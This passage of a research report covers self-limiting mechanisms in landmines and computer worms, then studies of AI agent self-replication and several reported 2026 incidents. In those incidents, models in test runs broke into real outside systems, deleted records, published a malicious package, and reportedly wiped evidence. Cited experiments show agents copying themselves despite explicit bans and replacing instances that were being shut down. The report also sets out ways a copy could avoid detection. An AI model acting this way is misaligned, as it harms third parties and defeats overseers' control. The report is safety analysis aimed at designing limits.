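The draft was weaker than Amended Protocol II in other ways. It gave no maximum duration or failure rate, and the words "and/or" meant that an off-switch alone would be enough. An off-switch is an active limiter, which works only if somebody notices the problem and the signal gets through. Amended Protocol II requires scattered anti-personnel mines to have both a timer and a back-up that needs no signal. The draft was also provisional, since the group had agreed that no part was settled until all of it was.

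In August 2026 the ICRC responded to a later draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It supported the text as a basis for a treaty but objected that the draft no longer restricted targets to those that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A shorter mission would give the bus less time to change roles, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

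The ICRC also wanted a complete ban on autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is almost the wording of the Mine Ban Treaty. Under this ban, as under the treaty, no limit on duration or area would make such a weapon lawful.

### What the review conference decided

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the September report as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, although the report did not fully reflect the progress made. But according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Turkey stated before the report's adoption that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

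The parent convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference agreed to develop new rules within two years and left open whether they would be binding. Its Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks.

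*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a treaty supporter's account of how the wording became weaker during the last night. At about two in the morning, the text contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

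The conference therefore adopted no binding limit on how long or where an autonomous weapon may operate. Future rules will need the agreement of all 128 member states, and Farge reports that some observers and former officers want governments to consider talks elsewhere. The Mine Ban Treaty is a precedent. Its supporters negotiated it outside this convention in 1996–1997 and obtained a total ban, but without the United States or Russia.

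### An autonomous minelayer

On 19 May 2026, soldiers at Camp Grayling, Michigan, tested a driverless version of the Volcano mine-scattering system. *Warfighter milestone* (Chambers, 2026), an Army article, describes two trials. In the first, four soldiers fired the dispenser by remote control. In the second, the system laid two minefields in separate areas at the same time without needing human intervention.

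One truck can lay up to 960 mines in a strip about 1,100 metres long and 120 metres wide. That is roughly 32 acres, which *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) also reports. If every mine armed and the load only just met the treaty's limit for scattered anti-personnel mines, about one of the 960 would still work after 120 days.

Automation could make mines both safer and more common. Chambers writes that the system automatically records the exact coordinates of each obstacle on a shared digital map. That could have reduced the danger in 1991, when ground units moved through minefields that the Air Force had not reported. But the system also keeps engineers away from the front line and lets several vehicles fire remotely, which removes some of the risk and labour that might otherwise discourage an army from laying mines.

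The autonomy in these trials applied to the truck, not to the mines' timers, so the same questions about the timers' reliability remain. Amended Protocol II's timer requirement for remotely delivered mines does not normally cover mines that a ground vehicle throws less than 500 metres. An army could therefore use this truck to lay anti-personnel mines without timers if it fenced, marked and guarded the area. The American rule that every mine must self-destruct within 30 days is policy, and a later secretary could change it.

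## Computer worms built to stop

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another and runs on each. Worms are the closest precedent for an AI agent that copies itself, because the limiter in both is just code. Worms are simpler, since they follow fixed steps and are tiny compared with a model's weights.

The makers of some worms tried to limit how long they spread, how many copies ran or which computers they affected.

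### The Xerox worms

The first programs to be called worms were research tools. John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, where more than 100 networked computers sat mostly idle at night. Their 1982 paper, *The "Worm" Programs*, describes a worm as a group of linked copies, called segments, each running on its own machine. One worm put a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another was an alarm clock that telephoned people.

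Each segment carried the number of machines that the whole worm should occupy. The segments used this number both to limit copies and to replace missing ones. If one segment stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine and copied the program to it.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running. By morning dozens of machines had crashed, and any that they restarted soon picked up the worm and crashed again. Some of the machines running it were probably behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copying error had corrupted the program, so that each new segment crashed as it started. The worm stayed short of its full number of segments and kept trying new machines. Its limit applied only to working segments, so the number of crashes had no limit.

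The researchers had built in an emergency stop. A separate control program sent a special message over the network that stopped every worm, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. The stop worked because the faulty program could still receive the message and act on it. If the corruption had affected that part of the code, somebody would have had to find and switch off each machine.

A broken connection could also defeat the limit. If the network split between the segments of a two-segment worm, each segment would treat the other as dead and start a replacement. When the connection came back, four machines would be running the worm.

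Shoch and Hupp later added a monitoring program, the "worm watcher", which could shrink or shut down any worm that grew too large. After the early tests, the worms ran without trouble until somebody stopped them, and one ran for over a month.

Two simpler protections seem to have held throughout. The worms contained no code for writing to a machine's own disk, so they could not damage the files there. The machines also gave a worm no way to interrupt a running program, so it could take over only idle machines. But the conditions were favorable, because the worms ran on the researchers' own network with the cooperation of the people who used the machines.

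### The Morris worm's unreliable check

Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) reports that on the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the internet, which at the time connected more than 60,000 computers.

Morris did try to limit the number of copies. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, which draws on court documents, the worm asked each computer whether it already had a copy and skipped those that answered yes. But Morris worried that administrators would protect their computers by programming them to answer yes falsely, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes.

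That was far too often. A computer that answered yes 70 times would have gained about ten extra copies, each contacting other computers. Infected machines slowed to a fraction of their normal speed, email backed up, and administrators spent at least a day fighting the worm.

Morris weakened the check because a reliable one would have given everyone else an easy defence. Anyone who wants a program to survive opposition faces the same conflict, because opponents can use a reliable limiter against it.

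### Stuxnet's dates, copies and targets

Stuxnet, a worm designed to sabotage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, had all three kinds of limit. Security companies identified it in 2010, and press reports link it to the United States.

The earliest known version of Stuxnet spread only through project files for a Siemens engineering program. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found that this version had a stop date of 4 July 2009. Its makers produced a successor on 22 June, 12 days before that date. The newer versions spread in more ways and had a stop date of 24 June 2012. The campaign therefore continued after the first stop date, although that date may have retired the earliest version.

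The 2012 date stopped only part of Stuxnet's spread. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, found that the date stopped the worm from infecting USB sticks. One method of spreading over networks had already expired in June 2011, while another had a cut-off of January 2030. Any such cut-off also depends on the infected computer's clock being right.

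These dates limited the worm's copying but not its sabotage. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) found nothing in the worm that could disable the malicious code on industrial controllers it had already infected.

The limit on copies, too, applied only to each USB stick. According to the security company Symantec, an infected stick deleted its copy of the worm after infecting three computers. But each of those computers could infect more sticks, so the total could still triple with every round of infection.

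By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries. About 60% were in Iran, and some 40,000 were elsewhere. The true number was probably higher, because the count included only computers that could contact the worm's control servers. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. It described the infections beyond the original target as likely "collateral damage".

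Langner rejects the popular explanation that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz, because the worm never tried random internet addresses. It spread only between computers that shared a network or exchanged USB sticks. In his account, contractors at Natanz carried it to their other clients on laptops, and remote connections between offices then took it across continents. If so, the limit on spread worked as written, but the networks the worm could use reached far beyond one site. Langner thinks the makers expected and accepted this, since the worm sent them details of the machines it infected.

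The limit on targets appears to have held. The sabotage code acted only on controllers whose set-up matched the equipment at Natanz, and it is not known to have damaged equipment elsewhere. The makers had their own reason to get this right, because damage at an unrelated factory could have exposed the operation. Owners of the other infected computers still had to remove the worm, and at first they could not know that it would not harm them.

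### WannaCry's web address

WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May 2017, encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom. Wordfence's *New WannaCry Ransomware and How to Protect Yourself*, published a few days into the attack, reports 200,000 victims in 150 countries. British hospitals had to divert ambulances.

That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, as he recounts in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He registered it, as he had several thousand others in the previous year, because doing so routinely let him count infected computers. The registration stopped the worm, although he did not realise it for several hours. An employee even told him that registering the address had triggered the encryption. Hutchins settled the question by running the worm on a test machine, where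 it encrypted his files only when he blocked its access to the address.

Hutchins thinks the makers added this check to prevent researchers from studying the worm, so they may not have intended it as a limit. Some test environments answer for every web address, even unregistered ones. An answer from an unregistered address would therefore suggest that the worm was being watched, and the worm would shut down. Because every copy checked the same address, a single registration shut them down worldwide.

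The check kept WannaCry inactive only while somebody kept the address online, the opposite of a dead man's switch. Hutchins's servers came dangerously close to their maximum load that day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped ensure that nobody mistook them for criminal infrastructure. A network administrator who made that mistake and blocked the address would have let the worm run.

### Variants that bypassed the check

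Hutchins warned that the makers could remove the check and try again. New variants appeared within days, and Wordfence reported that someone had stopped one of them by registering another address.

That approach did not work for long. SiliconANGLE's *Two years on, WannaCry ransomware is targeting more computers than ever* (2019) reports that the security company Sophos had found 12,480 variants of WannaCry. Sophos analysed 2,725 of them, all detected in late 2018, and every one could bypass the check. Over three months, Sophos's software blocked 5.1 million attempts by infected computers to infect its customers' machines.

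This sample overstates how often variants lacked a working check, because copies that the check had stopped would not have been attempting infections. The same selection happens outside the sample, where copies without a working check keep spreading after the others stop, so a single altered copy can eventually replace the original.

Most of the later variants were less harmful than the original. SearchSecurity reports that their encryption no longer worked. Andrew Brandt of Sophos suggested that interrupted transfers might have corrupted the files, though he had not seen this happen. WannaCry checked whether a computer was already infected, according to IT-Online, so a broken copy could keep a working one out. Sophos' *WannaCry Aftershock* raises the possibility that the variants had become an "unwanted vaccine". Morris had weakened the infection check in his own worm to prevent a similar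 effect.

### Which limits held

| Kind of limit | Example | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Stuxnet's stop dates | Partly: they differed by method, and new versions replaced old ones |
| Number of copies | Xerox's set number of segments | Not reliably, until the researchers improved the controls |
| Number of copies | Morris's check for existing copies | No, because Morris overrode it |
| Number of copies | Stuxnet's three computers per USB stick | Unclear, but it did not limit the total |
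| Targets | Xerox's restriction to idle machines | Yes |
| Targets | Stuxnet's check for the equipment at Natanz | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Stop signal | Xerox's emergency message | Yes |
| Stop signal | WannaCry's web address | For the original, but not for later variants |

Four worms are too few to establish a rule, but the limits on targets worked best. One likely reason is that Stuxnet's check was fail-safe in one respect, since its sabotage code left the equipment alone if it found no match. WannaCry's check lacked this protection, so the worm spread if it got no answer.

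The limits on the number of copies did worst, partly because no segment or copy could reliably tell how many there were. The Xerox worms became stable after their makers gave the segments more information about one another and added a monitor outside the worm. Nobody can monitor every machine on the open internet this way.

### Proposals for limiting state cyber operations

In *Responsible Cyber Offense*, Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) expect offensive cyber operations to continue and argue that states should conduct them responsibly and minimise the harm to societies. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of the article, major powers must make these operations more predictable to reduce the risk to cyberspace as a whole.

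An earlier paper on cyber weapons, by Bellovin, Landau and Lin, says that for a state to use such a weapon with discrimination, it must be able to aim the weapon at chosen targets, and the weapon must do as little harm as possible to anything else. The paper also suggests ways to prevent reuse. For example, after an operation the attacker could disclose the software flaw it had exploited so that potential victims could fix it. Dave Aitel, who later co-wrote *Responsible Cyber Offense*, objected in *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (CyberSecPolitics, 2016) that historical evidence did not support the paper's conclusions about reuse.

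A state may also be unable to keep such a promise. Perkovich and Levite (2017) point out that the effects of cyber weapons can be hard to predict. Stuxnet partly supports this, because its makers could check in advance what equipment it would sabotage but had much less control over where contractors would carry it.

An article in War on the Rocks argues instead that people may exaggerate the unintended consequences of cyberattacks and that the effects may be temporary. The evidence from WannaCry is mixed. More than a year after the outbreak, it was still producing millions of infection attempts, but most variants could no longer encrypt anything.

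WannaCry is the strongest evidence for the danger of reuse. It spread with the help of an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, and WannaCry's makers did not have to follow any limits the agency had placed on its own use of the tool. Langner likewise warned that others could adapt Stuxnet's methods for different targets. They would not have to keep Stuxnet's stop dates or its check for the equipment at Natanz.

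Stop signals may also fail to get through. Langner writes that Stuxnet's makers lost all online control in August 2010, when Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked their servers. This defensive block would also have prevented an order to stop spreading from reaching the worm. The operators of Flame, a related program that also targeted Iran, could still reach at least some copies after its discovery in 2012. SecurityWeek reports that they sent a kill command to remove all traces of it, which protected the attackers as well as ending the intrusion.

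Outsiders can also misuse a stop signal. Anyone who gained control of WannaCry's address could take it offline and let the original worm run again. Someone who could forge the stop signal for a company's AI agents could shut them all down in the middle of useful work. Requiring proof of who sent the signal would make forgery harder, but it would not help an owner whose signal never reached the agents.

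## How far AI agents can keep running, spread and copy themselves

A computer worm usually fails on a machine its maker did not plan for. An AI agent might work out what to do there, but it would have far more to copy. Researchers have tested whether agents can make working copies of themselves, mostly on computers set up for the purpose. In 2026, some companies' models also reached real outside systems during tests that should have been closed off from them.

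In October 2026 the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguished three things that news coverage tends to call escaping or going rogue. Breaking in means getting into a computer that the agent has no permission to use. Breaking out means leaving the environment meant to contain it. Full escape means that the agent runs, and keeps running, on computers that the people responsible for it do not control.

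An agent that breaks into another company's server usually still depends on a model running on its developer's computers, so the developer can cut it off. The developer loses that option if the agent escapes fully, which requires a copy of some model's weights, processors to run them on, and an owner of those processors who does not notice the copy or cannot remove it.

### Copying on request

In the simplest tests, researchers tell an agent to copy itself and see whether it can. Earlier work at Fudan University found that 11 of 32 AI systems could do this with no human help. Each system had ten trials and no step-by-step instructions, and some models with only 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) succeeded. The task was mostly writing code and typing commands, which language models do well, and the agents did not have to break into anything.

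In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, copying them onto other computers and keeping access to those computers. The seven leading models it tested were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a provider's website, but they struggled to copy themselves onto other computers and keep their access. The institute cautioned that a model that passed the tests for every part might still fail to replicate itself from start to finish.

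Multiplication explains much of that gap. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes another test in which an agent found a weakness about 80% of the time, made use of it in about 53% of those cases and then copied itself in 88%:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

The agent had ready-made tools for the copying step, so the 88% is generous. By the same arithmetic, an agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes all ten in 35% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes them in 90%. A model that rarely finishes the whole job may therefore be only slightly less reliable at each step than one that usually does.

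### Breaking in and installing a model

In a May 2026 study, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into another machine on a test network without human help, then start a working model there with a copy of its own harness and instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. A year earlier, the success rate was about 6%.

Both of those models installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than copies of themselves, because their developers keep their weights private. Qwen models also attempted the task, and their results are a better measure of self-replication. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6–19% of attempts. Qwen3.6-27B, less than a quarter of the size, succeeded in 33% while running on a single A100, a data-centre processor that costs thousands of dollars.

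A successful copy could repeat the process against a new target. As with a contagious disease, the number of copies would grow if *R*, the average number of new copies that each one makes, were above 1. If every copy of Qwen3.6-27B made one attempt with a 33% chance of success, *R* would be 0.33 and the chain would soon die out. With four attempts each, *R* would be about 1.3 and the number would keep growing.

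That calculation assumes an endless supply of targets as easy as those in the test. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that the test machines were deliberately vulnerable. Each new machine would also need a processor that can run the model. Palisade showed that agents can carry out the whole sequence, but its percentages don't predict how often they would succeed on a defended network.

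### Copying without a request

An agent might also copy itself because copying helps with some other task. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* by putting 21 models in charge of a simulated online service. Each model had ten trials in each setting. The agent was part of the service, which ran on a cluster, a group of computers managed together. When too many requests came in, the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level.

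An agent could legitimately do this by starting more copies of itself, so the researchers counted copying as a risk only when the agent made more copies than the job required. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 20 copies over its ten trials and never exceeded the requirement, while Qwen-2.5-72b made 66 and exceeded it every time.

Zhang and colleagues published results from two variations for four of the models. In the first, the instructions forbade the agent to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. The second kept that ban and added a warning that the agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed at its task. The table gives the number of trials, out of ten, in which each model made at least one copy.

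| Model | Original task | Resources forbidden | Resources forbidden, shutdown for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32b, without step-by-step reasoning | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped copying entirely under the ban, but their figures show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also take the o4-mini result as a sign that the threat of shutdown can override a rule, but the difference is one trial in ten, which could easily be chance, and the other three models did not change.

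The effect of the ban is clearer. Two of the four models kept copying themselves in at least nine out of ten trials even when explicitly told not to use the resources that copying needs. The ban did conflict with the agent's task, since it still had to relieve the overload. But real instructions often conflict too, and a written rule is a weak limiter if the agent breaks it whenever it interferes with the task.

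In a second scenario, also in the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service to save resources, and the agent had instructions to keep the service available. The researchers recorded an "escape" if the agent set up a new, separate installation of itself that the process was not shutting down.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven of ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 in five and Claude Sonnet 4 in four. Llama-3.1-70b made no copies. The two Claude models had never made too many copies in the overload task, but here Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in seven trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in nine. A model's restraint in one situation therefore did not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

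None of these was an escape in Sourbut's sense. The new installation was in the same cluster, and the agent created it with tools and permissions the researchers had given it. The copies made by Claude, GPT-4o and o4-mini were not full replicas, because they didn't contain the models' weights. Those models ran on their developers' servers throughout. The scenario also cannot distinguish a wish to survive from obedience, because an agent told to keep a service running has a reason to replace what somebody shuts down.

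### Television boxes and simulated devices

If a copy of an AI agent needed a data-centre processor, few machines could host it, and most of those would have professional staff. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether smaller models could copy themselves using less powerful hardware. They estimate that small models may be months away from being able to spread this way across devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes.

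Their experiments covered separate parts of the problem. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. In another, the researchers themselves split a larger model across 15 Android television boxes, none of which had enough memory for the whole model. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the larger model was a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, and each box cost about $55.

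Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. An agent may need hundreds of such answers to finish a job, so a job that takes minutes in a data centre would take days on these boxes.

The third experiment tested whether agents could copy themselves. The researchers set up eight cloud machines behind a firewall to imitate Android devices, and placed an agent on one. The agent had to find the others, copy itself to each and start a working model there. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four out of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be from about 28% to 99%. Smaller models managed many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

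The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two limits that Zhou and Freeman acknowledged. The simulated devices required no login, so the result is an upper bound on success in the real world. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, the model that directed the copying. GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model from machine to machine but did not copy itself. It stayed on a separate server throughout, so switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

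Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system project, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, which had explicit instructions to spread. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher, raised similar objections. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick took the work as a reminder to watch for when an ability appears.

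Kurtzer is right that nothing in these tests replicated itself, but Zhou and Freeman's warning is a forecast. It depends on small models continuing to improve at their past rate. If they do, the researchers roughly estimate that one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. It would have matched GLM-5.2 only on machines without a login, and it would still have to get into real devices and run fast enough on them to direct its own copying.

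Unlike ordinary worms, a self-copying agent might get better as it spreads. WannaCry's later copies were often broken, and none could learn from earlier attempts. But when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

### The 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI attributed to models it was testing, was the first of several such incidents disclosed that summer. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. In all four, a Claude model was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left the connection open. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

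- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the exercise, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon the task.
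- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to reach a security company's database.

These models broke into systems, but they hardly had to break out of their test environments, because the intended barrier was the lack of a network connection and somebody had connected the network by mistake. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

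No model copied itself in any of the four cases. The Mythos 5 package spread to 15 systems, but it was not a copy of the model. That run is also relevant to whether an agent could pay for its own computing power, because Mythos 5 looked for money to buy a phone number it needed for the task and failed to get any.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let the task continue, and that the models had been reckless. The researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 case from various points with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

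In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no sign that any model in the four incidents had hidden its actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. It has commissioned METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

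A separate case seems worse in one respect, because it reportedly involved concealment. In early August the AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had acted against real people and organisations during the institute's tests. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that this included attempts to trick people into adding malicious code to a software project. According to Fortune (2026), agents running on Anthropic's model also created fake profiles and wiped evidence of what they had done. Anthropic had not yet assessed this case, so its finding of no concealment does not cover it. OpenAI announced a further incident on the same day.

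People disagree about how to describe these events. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom considers the Hugging Face attack the clearest warning yet that AI is approaching dangerous levels of ability. In *What do the latest "rogue AI" security incidents mean for businesses?*, Goncalves De Oliviera is sceptical of the "rogue" story, which by then also included models from Meta. A commentator quoted by Fortune objected that the agents in Anthropic's case were only doing what people had told them to.

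The instructions explain why the models attacked something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for an attack. But no one had told the models to attack those companies, and Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real. For anyone designing limits, why the models attacked matters less than how they acted when the limits were unclear. The exercises had never stated which systems were off limits, and most of the models did not stop to ask.

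### Whether anyone would notice a copy

The tests and the incidents have covered different parts of what an escape would take:

| | In tests | On real outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Yes, on machines with planted flaws | Yes, in several incidents |
| Installing a working model on another machine | Yes, with open-weight models | Not in Anthropic's four cases, and not reported in the others |
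| Copies that make further copies | Yes, on machines with planted flaws | No known case |
| Full escape | No | No known case |

Some security experts doubt that the bottom rows will matter soon, because they expect defenders to notice the copying. The size of the files supports this expectation. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.6-27B take up 54 gigabytes and would take 72 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. Running the model then keeps an expensive processor busy. On a company network, either the transfer or the processor use could raise an alarm. The experts who spoke to Live Science worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks, which doesn't require the agents to escape.

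Smaller model files would be harder to spot. Anthropic's researchers shrank theirs by storing each parameter in fewer bits, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026). At four bits per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, roughly as much as a film, so downloading it to a television box looks like normal use.

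Anthropic's own experience also suggests that detection can be slow. The company did not find the Opus 4.6 incident of January 2026 until August, even though it had the full record in its own files. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident. Anthropic later tested its monitors on the three earlier cases. The new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated.

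Defenders would have the advantage of speed. Zhou and Freeman expect a self-copying agent on household devices to take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days and nobody intervened, it would take two months to spread from one device to a million, whereas WannaCry spread around the world within days. Defenders could stop the growth by cleaning or unplugging half of the infected devices in each doubling period. They would need the owners' help, though, and the long persistence of WannaCry suggests that many owners would be slow to act.

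## Permissions and computing power that run out unless renewed

An owner has to notice that a television box is infected and then unplug it. A lease, by contrast, is a permission or resource that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it, so an agent that depends on one stops when everybody forgets about it. Stopping an agent by command requires much more, because somebody has to send the command, it has to arrive, and the agent or its machine has to obey.

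*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to switch off an AI chip remotely. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a signal to stop, but would gain nothing by blocking a renewal.

A lease is not quite as passive as the battery in a mine, because something outside the agent has to check the date or count the spending and then refuse access. A flat battery cannot power a fuze, but an expired password still works if the server doesn't check the date.

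Data packets on the internet already have a limit of this kind. Each packet can make only a set number of hops between machines before a router discards it, so misdirected packets cannot circulate for ever. In 2024 the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain suggested a similar limit for agents, which would stop after a certain number of steps until a person revived them (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja (2024), in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*).

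Four kinds of lease could apply to an agent:

| Lease | Who renews it | What happens at expiry | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credential | The system that issued it, at the request of a person or program | Other systems refuse the agent | In use, but often optional |
| Budget | Whoever pays | The agent can buy nothing more | Prepaid computing exists; stricter designs are research |
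| Session tied to a task | Whoever starts the next task | The agent loses the task's permissions | Mostly research |
| Chip licence | A company, a regulator or several governments | The chip stops or slows down | Proposed for AI chips |

### Credentials that expire

Developers often give an agent a long-lived key because that is the fastest way to get a trial working. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that anyone who gets hold of such a key can use it. Many agents run only briefly, but their credentials sometimes stay valid after they stop. A later agent might find these orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access.

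The tools for doing better already exist. NIST names OAuth 2.0, a standard for lending access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, which gives programs their own identities. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a NIST project to demonstrate how such standards could apply to agents, though a demonstration would not require anyone to use them.

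*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) examines A2A, a protocol that lets agents from different companies work together. A2A's guidelines also recommend short-lived tokens without requiring them, and some tokens last for hours. During that time, a thief could use a stolen token to make the same hotel booking repeatedly.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes setting the length of each lease by how risky the permission is:

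longest lease = 60 minutes ÷ weight of the permission

Permissions with a higher weight expire sooner. Reading has a weight of one, so an agent may hold permission to read for 60 minutes. Writing has a weight of three, so permission to write lasts only 20 minutes. Holding permissions also uses up a budget. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all the extra permissions at once, whether or not the agent cooperates.

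Other designs tie the credential to a heartbeat, a regular signal from the program in charge of the agent. If that program crashes, the agent's authority soon lapses. But *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that ending a credential may not end the work the agent started with it. The agent may have used the credential to get another one, or to set up a job that never checks the original again. An agent with one hour's access to a server could schedule a nightly task that runs for years.

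*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) closes part of this gap with a rule that no agent can pass on a permission for longer than it holds it. An agent with three hours left on a permission cannot grant it to a helper for four hours. The nightly task would need a separate rule requiring the server to check for a valid lease every time the task runs.

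### Budgets of money and computing

A budget limits how much an agent can do, but it needs an end date to limit how long the agent lasts. An agent with $700 lasts a week if it spends $100 a day and ten weeks if it spends $10 a day.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example with limits on both spending and time. Alice lets an agent she owns trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which its authority expires automatically. The example does not cover what happens to the profits. If they count towards the agent's budget, a successful agent can keep increasing the amount it may spend, and only the end date limits it.

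A budget can also refill by accident. If an agent crashes and asks again for money a person has just approved, a system that treats this as a new request will grant the full budget again after every crash. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes a design called CapLease that prevents this. Each approval creates one lasting record with an end date and a fixed number of uses. A repeated request returns the same record with whatever is left in it, even if the agent has started a new session.

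The simplest way to limit an agent's computing power is to require someone to keep paying for it. Zittrain considers this a natural checkpoint because regular payments keep a person in touch with the agent and leave a trail back to them. But he adds that someone could buy ten years of computing in advance and walk away. Billing afterwards creates a milder version of the same problem, since the agent runs on credit until a payment fails.

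### Sessions that end with the task

Ideally, a lease would last exactly as long as the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that an expiry time is a poor substitute because a credential may outlast the task or expire in the middle of it. An action that was acceptable at the first step may also be wrong at the fiftieth, after the user has changed the instructions.

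*CreepScope* (2026) compares four ways of granting access. They can be illustrated with the agent that puts a weather forecast into a spreadsheet:

- With full access, it can use every tool on the system until it finishes.
- With access limited to the task, it has the weather and spreadsheet tools from start to finish.
- With access on demand, it gets each tool when it first needs it, then keeps it.
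- With a lease for each step, it loses the weather tool before it opens the spreadsheet.

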